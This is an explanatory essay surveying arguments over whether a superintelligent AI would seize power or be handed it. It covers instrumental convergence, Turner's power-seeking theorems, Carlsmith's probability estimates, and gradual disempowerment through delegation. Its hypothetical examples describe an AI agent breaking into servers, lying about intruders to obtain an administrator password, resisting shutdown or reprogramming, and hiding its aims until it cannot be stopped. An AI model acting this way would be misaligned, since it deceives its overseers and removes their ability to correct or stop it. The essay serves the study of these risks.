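# Whether a superintelligent AI would seize power or be given it

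## What it means for an AI system to take power, be given it, or absorb it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. It can gain control of a company's servers in more than one way. It can find a flaw in the company's software, break in and create an account for itself. Or the company can give it the administrator password because it installs updates faster than the staff do. In both cases, the agent can then read every file and lock any employee out.

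Most writers who argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic assume that an AI system would gain power over something as large as an economy or a government. They disagree on how this would happen. Some expect a sufficiently capable system to take power against people's wishes. Others think people will hand over power one decision at a time, because each handover is easy and convenient. The disagreement has practical consequences, because better security does not prevent people from handing over power voluntarily.

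Writers on this question usually have in mind a superintelligence, an AI system that far outperforms humans in nearly all intellectual work, including planning and persuasion. *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2025) adds speed and scale, describing systems that could run hundreds of times faster than people and replace whole companies or nations. A system is aligned if it has the goals its developers or users intend, and under control if people can understand, limit, correct and stop it, whatever its goals.

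Alignment and control do not always go together. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), Risto Uuk, Santeri Koivula and colleagues point out that sufficient safety measures might keep an unaligned system under control. They also hold that a perfectly aligned system would remain controllable. Aguirre disagrees with the second claim. In *Control Inversion* (2025), he says meaningful human control requires that people be able to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that even a superintelligence with ideal goals would think too fast and in too complex a way for that control to mean much.

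### Power to and power over

"Power" can mean "power to", the ability to bring about outcomes, or "power over", the ability to determine what others do or what happens to them. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales takes this distinction from political theory and applies it to AI takeover, in which AI systems actively gain power in a way that disempowers humanity. He does so because an argument for expecting takeover can switch from one sense to the other without anyone noticing.

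In one of Bales's examples, a researcher who finds a cure for cancer grows rich and can do more than before, and so can the patients. Nobody loses anything or has to take orders from the researcher. An AI system in the researcher's place could gain just as much ability to do things ("power to") without having power over anyone. The same is true of a new mining technique that increases the supply of ore for everybody.

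"Power over" is always held over another person, but it need not harm them. Bales borrows the philosopher Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach, who sets the training and decides who plays where, with the team's consent and for the players' good. It would be odd to say that the coach has disempowered them. Bales reserves the word "domination" for illegitimate power over people.

The distinction matters for instrumental convergence, the claim that many different final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same means, such as resources and survival. Bales reads this as a claim about "power to". It may explain why a system with almost any goal would acquire money and computers, but it does not follow that people would lose anything, and Bales sets out what else would have to be true for that to happen. In practice, the same resource can give an agent both kinds of power. The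 administrator password lets the agent install updates, which is "power to", and lock out the finance department, which is "power over". Bales defines "power over" as an ability, so the agent has it even if it never locks anyone out.

### Who made the move, and whether people can undo it

Most of the cases in this literature can be sorted by whether a person or the system itself took the step that gave the system its power, and by whether people can undo it.

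Existing definitions of "loss of control" cover both AI systems taking power and people giving it to them, but often don't distinguish the two. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on AI loss of control (2026) applies the term to models that depart so far from authorised constraints that a human operator can no longer prevent the outcome. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) comes closer to separating cases by who acts. In "passive" loss of control, people delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. In "active" loss of control, systems behave in ways that undermine human control. Researchers have mostly studied active cases that nobody intended, and Uuk and colleagues exclude delegation from their review. The amount of research on each route is therefore a poor guide to which is more likely.

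Revocability is whether people can in practice take back authority they have given, whatever their formal rights. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, holds that people who nominally have control but cannot exercise it have already lost it. Revocability comes in degrees. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, in which loss of control means that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". These situations are very different, because in the first people can still choose to regain control. Revocability is also separate from the amount of damage. Uuk and colleagues cite a scheme by Stix and colleagues that grades loss of control by severity and by persistence. A grave failure that people can interrupt counts as "bounded", and only one that is both grave and hard to interrupt counts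 as "strict".

The break-in at the company is a seizure because the AI system gains power by its own actions, without authorisation. Whether people can undo it depends on what the agent does next. If the staff spot the new account on Monday and delete it, the seizure lasts only a weekend. Aguirre likewise argues that the danger from a rogue system could be relatively minor as long as people can still shut it down, and that the danger grows if the system deceives them or copies itself elsewhere.

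People grant power to an AI system when they knowingly give it access, resources or authority to decide, as when a company gives an agent a password. In the simplest case, the grant is informed and revocable because the company knows what the password opens, logs what the agent does with it, and can change it without much trouble.

Even here the agent gains some control, because it has to interpret the company's instructions. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control, which Uuk and colleagues review in order of how much latitude the system has. In the first, the system follows orders to the letter, which is dangerous when an order is careless. An agent told to delete every inactive account would delete that of an employee on parental leave. In the second, the system applies common sense to the order, and in the third it works out what the person probably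 meant. In the fourth, it acts on what it believes people would approve of, without waiting for an order. More latitude prevents accidents caused by literal interpretation but makes the agent's behaviour harder to predict and steer.

Suppose that ten years pass. The company has let its administrators go, the agent has rebuilt the network in ways that no employee has followed, and every competitor runs on a similar agent. The board can still order a new password, but it won't, because the business would stop that afternoon. People made every decision that led here, but they can no longer withdraw the power they granted. It's debatable whether the grant was still informed by the end, since the board knew what it was giving away each year but never voted to make the arrangement permanent. Aguirre describes a chief executive whose role shrinks to clicking "yes, go ahead", and he compares AI systems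 at that stage to oil companies and the internet, which nobody can turn off either. When humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state in this way, as AI replaces them and without any coordinated attempt by AI to take power, the result is usually called gradual disempowerment.

### The manipulated grant

Suppose instead that the agent falsely tells an IT manager that intruders are inside the network and that it needs full access to stop them. The manager types in the password in response.

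The person who gave the password had the authority to give it, so this looks like a grant. Those who expect a superintelligence to take power reject that description because they count persuasion as a means of taking. The forum essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented* lists it with planning and coordination among the abilities that would let a more capable system take control of resources and institutions. Uuk and colleagues likewise include persuasion and strategic deception among the properties that contribute to loss of control. Ordinary moral judgement leans the same way, since hardly anyone would call it a gift when a man wires his savings to a swindler.

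Those who expect people to hand power over reply that the manager could have refused, called a colleague, or worked at a firm where no one person may give out that password. Any safeguard against this kind of loss has to act on a human decision, as it would with any other grant. They add that counting all successful persuasion as seizure makes the term far too broad, because any useful AI adviser will regularly change people's minds.

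So some persuasion must count as seizing power and some as being given it. *Human Control* (Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, 2023) describes corrigibility as a requirement that an agent follow a human overseer's instructions "without inappropriately influencing them". The distinction then depends almost entirely on which influence counts as inappropriate. Lying clearly does. People make a grant knowingly, and the manager did not know that the agent had invented the intruders. The episode was therefore a seizure, even though it went through a person. If the agent had given true reasons that the manager could check, it would have been a grant.

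Advice that nobody can check is much harder to classify. Aguirre thinks it is disingenuous to call it "advice" when the adviser is far more powerful than the person it advises, because that person cannot meaningfully understand the basis for the decision or be sure that the system would not have made an equally compelling case for a different one. There may not even be a single decision to examine. Bales, following the political theorist Steven Lukes, notes that one way to exercise power is to shape what people believe and prefer, and an AI system could influence a civilisation indirectly this way. If Aguirre is right about advice, informed grants of power become rarer as systems become more capable. With a superintelligence, there might be no evidence that both sides would accept as settling whether it took power or was given it.

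### Absorption

Aguirre uses "absorption" to mean the passing of power to an AI system from the people who built or deployed it to increase their own power, whether they give it up, the system seizes it, or both. He wrote in *Keep the Future Human* in March 2025 that advanced AI would "absorb and seek power", and made absorption the thesis of *Control Inversion* that November. The term identifies the builders as the ones who lose power, and lets one describe their loss without first deciding how much they gave away and how much the system took.

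The Future of Life Institute, in *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025), presents the paper as a correction to the belief that whichever country or company builds superintelligence first will gain unprecedented power and wealth. Aguirre is the institute's executive director, so this is advocacy as well as summary. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, reads the paper in *Import AI 435* (2025) as saying that humanity, even if it survived, would have disempowered itself "unwittingly". That description fits neither a grant of power, which people make knowingly, nor a seizure, which the system carries out, and this is probably the best reason for having a third term, "absorb".

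The word "grant" can mislead, because power can be granted by people to an AI or by an AI to people. According to the subtitle of *Control Inversion*, superintelligent agents would "absorb power, not grant it". Granting here would mean that the AI gives power to people, as a good tool makes its owner more capable. In the example of the company's password, people grant power to the AI.

The breadth of the term also makes detection difficult. An investigator can examine a break-in or find the email in which somebody sent the password, but absorption doesn't happen in a single event. To detect it, one would have to compare what the builders can still decide with what they could decide before.

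### People who take power with an obedient AI

None of these cases covers an executive who orders the agent to lock out the board of directors so that he can run the company alone. If the agent obeys, it may have a great deal of power to act, but the executive now has power over the board. Bales separates this possibility from AI takeover at the start of his paper, where he notes that a group of humans might use AI systems to seize power for themselves and so disempower everybody else.

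Alignment does not protect the board. Uuk and colleagues define it relative to a party, so an agent that pursues exactly what the executive intends is aligned to him even if it locks the board out. Aguirre, who has doubts about control, also warns that even perfectly loyal AI would leave "enormous problems", including a threat to the world's existing power structures severe enough to raise the risk of war.

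A rough test is what would happen if the executive changed his mind. If the agent would let the directors back in when he told it to, he holds the power. If it would not, or if he could no longer run the company without it, at least some of that power has passed to the agent, and he is in the position Aguirre predicts for the builders of superintelligence.

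## Theoretical arguments that a superintelligence would take power

Anyone who predicts that a superintelligence would take power has to show that it would have a reason to try and would probably succeed. The usual reason offered is instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom expects many intelligent agents with very different goals to pursue the same means: survival, protection of their present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

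The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of an AI system whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch coffee after someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to stay on. It also has a reason to stop its owners from reprogramming it to fetch tea, because less coffee would then arrive. Money and a better map of the building would help it too. None of this requires the system to dislike people or enjoy power. Nick Bostrom argues that a high level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so making a system more intelligent would not by itself make its goals kinder.

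One objection is that people are intelligent and have goals, yet few of them try to rule others. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, replies that this has a lot to do with their circumstances. Most people are about as capable as their neighbours, face laws and social pressure, and would gain little from trying to take power. Most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, though hardly anyone devotes their life to founding a billion-dollar company. If he is right, human restraint is weak evidence about how a system that could gain power easily would behave.

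### A lead large enough to dominate the world

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked whether a single AI system could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate the world. He named six abilities that could produce one: improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, researching new technology and earning money. He considered self-improvement the most important, because a system could use its increased intelligence to acquire the other abilities. Such a system might hide its aims while it was weak, build up resources, and act openly only when nobody could stop it.

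Whether a superintelligence could take power depends heavily on how quickly it develops. If a system went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks, its rivals would have no time to catch up. If this took decades, several systems would probably reach that level at about the same time, and governments could respond along the way.

Earning money and influencing people both depend on other people's choices. A system that sold useful work and gave honest advice could openly become very powerful. Bostrom drew up his list to explain how an AI system could take over, but people might grant it much of the power he describes.

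### The power-seeking theorems

The argument that a superintelligence would take power was informal at first, and critics could dismiss it as a projection of human ambition onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle the matter mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model an agent that moves between a finite number of states. A reward function, which represents a goal, assigns a reward to each state, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much the agent values later rewards relative to earlier ones. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that maximizes total discounted reward.

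They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, which makes it a form of "power to". For a state *s*, and for reward functions *R* drawn from a probability distribution *D*, the formula is:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average over *R* of [V\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

V\* is the total discounted reward the agent collects from *s* onwards if it acts optimally for that *R*. Turner and colleagues subtract *R*(*s*), the reward for the agent's starting state, because the agent has no control over it. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

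For example, an agent has two possible actions. One shuts it down permanently. The other takes it into a corridor with three doors, each leading to a room it can never leave. The reward for each place is an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In shutdown, the agent receives the same random reward at every step. That reward averages 1/2, so the POWER of shutdown is 1/2. From the corridor, the agent can choose the best of three rooms. The highest of three such rewards averages 3/4, so the POWER of the corridor is 3/4. With only two rooms, it would be 2/3.

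Staying on is better than shutting down for three quarters of reward functions, if the agent is so patient that the one step it spends in the corridor makes no difference. Such an agent does best by ending up wherever the reward is highest, which could be shutdown or any of the three rooms. The four rewards are independent and follow the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the highest, and three of the four require staying on. This share equals the corridor's POWER only because the rewards run from 0 to 1. If they ran from 0 to 10, the corridor's POWER would be 7.5, but staying on would still be better for three quarters of reward functions.

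The theorem does not require independent rewards. Suppose an agent can either shut down or end up in one of three rooms, and the four outcomes have any four different rewards, say 9 for shutdown and 5, 3 and 1 for the rooms. The agent then prefers to shut down. But there are 24 ways to assign these rewards to the four outcomes, and 18 of them put the 9 in a room. Turner and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. If the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after another, then the action with more futures is better under at least as many reshuffles of the rewards as the action with fewer. In many environments shutdown leaves only one future, so avoiding it is better under most reshuffles.

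Real AI systems do not act optimally. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extended the result to a broad class of decision procedures, from optimal ones to ones that learn by trial and error. They argue that the result holds if the procedure is "retargetable", which means roughly that changing its settings can point it at different outcomes. This matters because developers want systems they can point at different tasks.

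### From keeping options open to disempowering people

The agent at the fork takes nothing from anyone, though Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects that they give no extended argument for this conjecture. He thinks the debate tends to conflate three increasingly strong claims: that power would help with many goals, that agents with those goals will pursue power, and that they will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses its power. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim. Thorstad has many uses for money, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

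He adds that avoiding shutdown matters only late in the story. Shutdown avoidance explains why people might fail to stop a system that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the system would try.

Thorstad also attacks the method of counting. Suppose the designers replace the single shutdown state with what he calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. In the fork example, they could split shutdown into nine sleeping states, each with its own random reward. Nine of the twelve possible end states are then sleeping states, so three quarters of reward functions favour going to sleep. If the count is a good guide to behaviour, people can remove the danger by adding harmless states. A defender will say that any intelligent agent would see that the sleeping states are all much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but it gives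 up the assumption behind the claim that few reward functions favour shutdown.

His last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on reshuffled versions of them. Someone who would rather help an old woman across the road than rob her would behave very differently if those two preferences were swapped, but it doesn't follow that this person could easily have grown up preferring robbery. Being able to list more crimes doesn't raise the risk either. How likely an AI system is to acquire dangerous values depends on its training, which Turner and colleagues leave out of their model.

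This last objection seems to me the most damaging. It replaces a question about the proportion of possible goals with one about what developers actually produce, which we can't answer using the theorems. It doesn't show that training will work, though.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney defends part of the idea that they would, without counting states. He measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes, and of probabilities of outcomes, that it can bring about. A surviving agent can always choose to do nothing, so it has every option that a destroyed agent has and usually many more. Tarsney proves that if one choice opens up everything that another does and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to take it. If the choice widens the agent's options in every direction, as a large sum of money roughly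 might, the agent is almost certain to take it, and would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to do so.

In real choices, one option rarely contains everything the other offers. A bank robber gains money, for example, but can no longer live as an honest citizen. Tarsney proves that no measure of power that counts as a convergent goal can rank every pair of options, and such a measure can't be used to predict choices between options it doesn't rank. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has argued along similar lines that disempowering people might close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper that treats human override as a disadvantage to an AI agent whatever its goals, replies to Gallow that the direction of the incentive can be derived without assuming anything about how goals are distributed. It concedes, however, that a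 direction without a magnitude is "an incentive, not a prediction".

Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. It is therefore most informative if something like a decisive strategic advantage is already within reach, and a separate argument has to show that it is.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In his 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith assigned a probability to each step of the argument. He focused on misaligned power-seeking, meaning efforts to gain or keep power that the designers did not intend and that come from problems with the system's objectives. An AI system that runs an electricity grid and wrongly cuts off a town during storms may do serious harm, but it does not threaten humanity's future. It would be more worrying if the system hacked into other computers to improve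 its planning, or resisted when engineers tried to disconnect it.

The systems he has in mind are better than the best humans at some tasks that bring power today, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would affect those plans. Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true.

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability | Running product |
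|---|---|---|
| Developers become able to make such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong reasons to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to make than versions that would seek power but still look worth deploying | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| The problem grows until nearly everyone has lost power for good | 40% | 5.4% |
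| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces how well humanity's future could go | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He calls the numbers subjective and unstable, and says his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% with his mood. When he put low and high values into every line of the calculation, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

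Multiplying the premises' probabilities may give too low an answer. People may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so a longer list of premises tends to produce a lower answer. They may also fail to fully imagine a world in which the earlier premises had come true, and so underestimate how likely the later ones would be in that world. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises were false, which is why Carlsmith regards the product as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two. The figures are more useful for locating disagreements than for forecasting.

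The third and fourth premises are about systems that people deploy. Before such a system seizes anything, someone has to decide that it looks useful and give it some access or authority. Carlsmith also thinks that a system with long-term goals might behave well long after deployment, because open defiance would not yet be worth the risk. During that time, people could keep giving it more authority because it had behaved well. His examples of power-seeking include making people more reliant on the system and getting them to do things for it. His 5% therefore includes seizures that begin with people granting the system some power, so it can't serve as the probability that AI systems take power rather than receive it.

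Thorstad mainly questions how severe the misalignment would be. A system that slightly overvalued green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to give far too little weight to the disempowerment of humanity, or value something else so much that it outweighed this. Russell imagines a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everybody tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad suggested this plan to GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, and it refused on sensible moral grounds. He concludes that language models understand instructions too well to make this sort of mistake.

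Thorstad's test shows that the model could recognise the right answer in conversation, but it is much weaker evidence of what a system would do during a long task with real tools. Carlsmith's worry is also about systems that understand what people want but have other objectives. Still, Thorstad is right that the known cases of misdirected goals fall far short of what the argument needs. In one, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys started hoarding keys. More recent laboratory tests with language models are more directly relevant.

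### How easy a takeover would have to be

In 2024 Carlsmith returned to the argument and asked when it would be rational for an AI system to try to take over the world.

To take power, a superintelligent AI would need to be able to make plans, act on them, and see them through. It would also have to consider a wide enough range of plans to include takeover. Finally, it would have to care about producing some outcome in the world, over a long enough period for a takeover to help. If its only goal were to bring someone coffee within five minutes, a takeover that took a year would be no use to it.

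Carlsmith expects developers to aim for most of these properties because they also make an AI a good assistant. A system that can run a company or design an experiment has to plan, persist and care about results. He is less sure that developers will want systems that care about the distant future, since a firm that wants a system to make money over the next year has no reason to build one that looks so far ahead.

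Finally, the system has to expect to do better by trying to take power than by not trying. Carlsmith says this depends on five things: how good its best peaceful alternative is, how much more it would value the world after a successful takeover, how strongly it objects to what it would have to do along the way, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be.

Whether a takeover attempt makes sense for a system depends on its chance of success, how much it would gain, and how bad failure would be. For illustration, suppose a system values its best peaceful option at 80 and a successful takeover at 100, after subtracting for any lying or killing it would rather avoid. If failure is worth 0, the attempt makes sense only when the chance of success is above 80%. If failure is worth −100, perhaps because people would delete the system and undo its work, the chance has to be above 90%.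 If success is worth only 81 and failure is worth 0, the system needs a chance of almost 99%. But if success is certain, a gain of one point is enough, and it doesn't matter how bad failure would be.

Carlsmith thinks the classic argument, which he associates mainly with Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, relies heavily on that last case. Bostrom describes an AI system that is told to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has succeeded. That benefit is too small to justify fighting a world war, so takeover makes sense only if it has almost no downside for the system.

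An aversion instilled by training is also less likely to prevent a takeover if the system has many possible routes to power. Suppose that training has given a system a strong aversion to lying. If it could take over in dozens of ways, it would probably find one that needed no lies, or none that it recognised as lies. If it could take over only by deceiving its operators, the same aversion might stop it, even if the training was fairly crude. This kind of protection is limited, because a system with too many inhibitions would be of little use.

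Carlsmith admits that his 2021 report moved too quickly past these trade-offs. They suggest there could be a period when AI systems are very useful but would be foolish to rebel. Carlsmith hopes people can use such systems to improve security and alignment research before stronger ones arrive. The danger remains, since people may eventually build systems that could take over easily.

### Whether intelligence is enough

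In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) of the research project AI Impacts questions whether being smarter than people would make it easy for an AI to take over. She compares a genius in the Stone Age with an average American today. The genius may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while the American can order drinks from across the ocean. The difference comes from what other people discovered, built and organised, and very little from the American's own intelligence.

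An AI system somewhat smarter than a person should not expect to outdo a society. The Manhattan Project still needed roughly a hundred thousand people working for several years, even though the mathematician John von Neumann was one of them. An AI system's power also depends on how others treat it, just as a person's power varies greatly with whether they have a job, own property, vote or hold office. Grace points out that people may choose not to give AI systems any of these things, in which case a great deal of intelligence might bring fairly little power. But she also sees a constant risk that a persuasive system would talk people into handing power over, for instance by claiming to belong to an oppressed minority.

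Grace's comparison with a single genius counts strongly against one clever machine taking power, but much less against a very large number of them. Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a model, each more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working at 10 to 100 times human speed. If this country chose to take over the world, he thinks it would have a fairly good chance of succeeding through weapons, cyberattacks, influence or manufacturing. Although it would have no bodies, he argues that it could take control of existing robots or build new ones. Grace also expects AI systems to be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating, and she accepts that enough of them together could take over. Her comparison no longer applies at the scale Amodei describes, but he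 does not show that all the copies would work towards the same end.

Grace also argues that a system can be good at producing some result without pursuing it by every possible means. She imagines software that plans how to keep Walmart profitable but never considers manipulating everybody's brain, because it learned to behave like someone who runs a business. She also suspects that most goals will be too short-term to justify taking power. Grace wrote in August 2022, when it was easier to picture an economy of AI systems that mostly answered requests. Amodei expects systems to become more coherent over time because longer tasks require it. That weakens her point about short-term goals, though even a task that lasts weeks is much shorter-term than a plan to take over the world.

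Grace anticipates Carlsmith's framework when she asks whether takeover would be worthwhile. She gives the example of her own wish for a good romance. Owning the universe might in principle help, but it would not be a sensible way to get one. She accepts that takeover would be easier for an AI system than for her, but she asks how much easier, and thinks nobody has shown that the difference is large enough to make a laughable plan the best one.

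Grace also applies the whole argument to corporations. They pursue goals that do not exactly match human values, and together they are far more capable than any individual, yet few people expect them to wipe out humanity. One possible reply is that companies consist of people, who can rein them in. Another is that companies may be less coherent or less intelligent than an advanced AI system would be. Carlsmith similarly says that human abilities and human values constrain companies in ways that would not apply to a fully non-human company. Grace answers that anyone making the argument then has to state these differences and show that they matter. She concludes that the risk is a reasonable concern but sees no way to regard catastrophe as overwhelmingly likely.

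### Amodei's more moderate version

Amodei rejects the claim that training will inevitably make powerful AI systems seek power. He is the chief executive of Anthropic, which builds such systems, so he knows the technology closely but also has a commercial interest in the answer. Pessimists argue that a model practising many different tasks will find that gaining power helps with most of them, and will carry that lesson into the real world. Amodei thinks they mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. In his experience, such neat predictions about how models will generalise from training often turn out wrong.

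Amodei objects most to the assumption that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. He says that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations and "personas" from their initial training text, and that later training mostly selects among these. Later training can also teach a model how to do a task, so the model does not have to work out its methods from the goal alone. This supports Thorstad's bank example, since a system with many motives may have reasons not to seek power, just as Thorstad has reasons not to rob a bank.

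Amodei then defends what he calls a "more moderate and more robust version" of the pessimistic position. Models already develop strange and unwanted behaviour for many reasons. Some of it will be coherent and persistent, and some of that will be destructive, at first on a small scale and later perhaps on a scale that threatens humanity. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, decide that people deserve extermination because they eat animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which it has to defeat everyone else. Amodei says these cases are not exactly power-seeking. A model might also develop a power-hungry personality and seek power without any further goal.

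The moderate version avoids most of Thorstad's objections because it does not rely on counting possible goals or on most of them leading to takeover. But it gives less guidance about what to expect. Amodei calls the probability of such a failure measurable but gives no figure. A system that acted out a paranoid character might be worse at hiding its intentions than Bostrom's patient strategist, so people might catch it earlier.

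### Lawful trade as an alternative

One critic of Carlsmith's 2024 framework thinks it omits the main reason to worry less about a violent takeover, namely that an AI system could do better by working and trading within the law. War destroys resources and can be lost. The usual reply is that powerful agents whose values differ from ours will always have a reason to overpower us. The critic objects that this argument would apply equally to humans. Almost everybody lives among people who do not fully share their values and together could easily overpower them, yet most are never attacked.

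In Carlsmith's framework, lawful trade makes the peaceful option more valuable. If its value rises from 80 to 95 in the example above, the chance of success that the system would need rises from 80% to 95%. The objection is therefore strong while a takeover would be difficult, but much weaker once a system is almost certain to win, because it might then gain more by taking everything than by paying for it. The comparison with human society has the same limit, since people keep the peace partly because no individual is strong enough to defeat all the others.

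The critic accepts that AI systems might lawfully outcompete people and end up with almost all the world's wealth. The critic argues that this would be much better than a violent takeover and not very bad in itself, because people could learn to identify with all intelligent beings and not only with humans. Others in the same discussion found even a peaceful takeover alarming. If AI systems owned nearly everything, people would have lost most of their influence through sales and contracts they had agreed to.

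Gaining power lawfully also depends on rights that AI systems do not automatically have. Grace expects that the proceeds of an AI system's work may go to its owners, since the system needs no wages to do what its developers trained it to do. A system that could not own property or keep what it earned would gain much less from trade. Denying it those rights would limit the power it could gain lawfully, but would also leave it with less to lose from trying to take power by force.

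## Theoretical arguments that people would hand power over

An AI system can run a power grid if the grid's owners put it in charge, without having to own property or win a war. Duncan Sabien predicts in *Takeover Not Required* (2025) that people will hand over this kind of control "willingly and enthusiastically". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published his essay that March in a series whose authors speak only for themselves. MIRI wants humanity to stop building more powerful AI systems before they become uncontrollable.

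### Why the most capable system would already be in charge

Sabien argues that the AI system that could threaten humanity would be the most capable one available, meaning the one that performs best on the widest variety of tasks. Companies and governments want that same system for their own work, and they connect the best AI they have to anything that could earn money or save lives. By the time a system is dangerous, it will therefore probably be running much of the economy and infrastructure, and nobody will have tried to keep it out.

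People hand control to AI systems because it works. In 2016, Google used an AI system from its DeepMind laboratory to cut the energy used to cool its servers by 40%. Such savings eventually become standard, and a company without them has higher costs than its competitors. Safety researchers once argued about whether developers would isolate an advanced system from all networks and let it exchange text only with a few trusted staff. But Sabien points out that developers now routinely let models write and run code with little oversight, and that other companies rush to connect each new model to their tools and databases. AI also makes it cheaper to convert old data and replace old software, so switching to a better system keeps getting easier.

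This argument works best if progress is gradual. A new system controls nothing on the day its training ends. If it were far more capable than its predecessor, it might be the first dangerous system while it existed only on its developer's computers. It would then still have to gain power over everything else, as in the sudden takeovers Bostrom considered. Sabien answers that no clear line separates today's AI from superintelligence, and that each version would take over the jobs of a slightly weaker one.

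In Sabien's essay, the threat comes from a system whose goals are incompatible with human survival, not from handing over power in itself. He leaves aside how a system would acquire such goals. His argument explains how a system could gain power without a fight. Whether it would then use that power against people depends on the questions about goals on which Carlsmith and Thorstad disagree.

### Two trading firms

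Companies that check their AI systems' decisions can lose ground to competitors that don't. Sabien imagines two investment firms that use equally good AI systems to choose their trades. One has a team that studies every recommendation, asks the system to explain it, and runs tests where the explanation is unclear. The other does whatever its system recommends. If the AI is reliably better than human traders, Sabien expects the unsupervised firm to earn much more, because it can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day.

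A hypothetical example shows how large the gap could be. Suppose the cautious firm has five reviewers who each need ten minutes per trade. Each reviewer can clear 48 trades in an eight-hour day, so the firm makes 240 trades a day, while the unsupervised firm makes 10,000. At an average profit of $10 a trade, before subtracting the reviewers' wages, the cautious firm earns $2,400 a day and the unsupervised firm earns $100,000.

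Reviewing every trade therefore pays only if it prevents expected losses of more than $97,600 a day. An expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. A mistake that costs $50 million and happens on one day in a thousand has an expected loss of $50,000 a day, so the firm would do better to accept the risk than to review every trade. If the same mistake happened on one day in a hundred, the expected loss would be $500,000 a day, and the reviewers would be well worth their cost.

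However, a firm can lose only what it has. Suppose that one day in a thousand, the system makes an error that costs $1 billion, mostly to other people. The expected cost is $1 million a day, about ten times the unsupervised firm's lead. But if the firm has only $50 million, it goes bankrupt and others bear the rest of the loss. Its own expected loss is still $50,000 a day, so it has no financial reason to hire reviewers. It might also have years of excellent results before the error. A catastrophe caused by an AI system would be a loss of this kind, since most of the victims would be outside the company that deployed it.

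Delegation should therefore stall where decisions are few and mistakes do serious harm, provided that the people who delegate bear the losses. A company that buys two competitors a year loses little by spending an extra week on each purchase. Delegation should go furthest in fast, repetitive work, and it will go too far wherever other people bear the losses.

Sabien's example offers only complete review or none, which leaves out an obvious compromise. A firm could send only its 240 largest trades to the reviewers, let the system make the other 9,760 alone, and lose almost no profit. If the largest trades carry most of the risk, the firm would get most of the protection of a full review. The example therefore exaggerates how much profit a firm must give up to be cautious. However, people at the firm would still see only 2.4% of the system's trades, and they would have to know in advance which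 trades were dangerous.

### Opacity and the cost of switching off

Even with unlimited time, the reviewers might not be able to understand a superintelligence's plan. A dog with an upset stomach can't understand that the cure may involve antibiotics from the Amazon and microscopes from Japan. Sabien expects people to be in a similar position if a superintelligence gives them a plan for curing all cancers, because they would want such a system for problems too complex for them. People could still judge a plan by its results, as regulators approve drugs based on trials without always knowing how the drugs work. But a trial reveals only the failures that happen during it, and a system hiding its aims would behave well until the trial was over.

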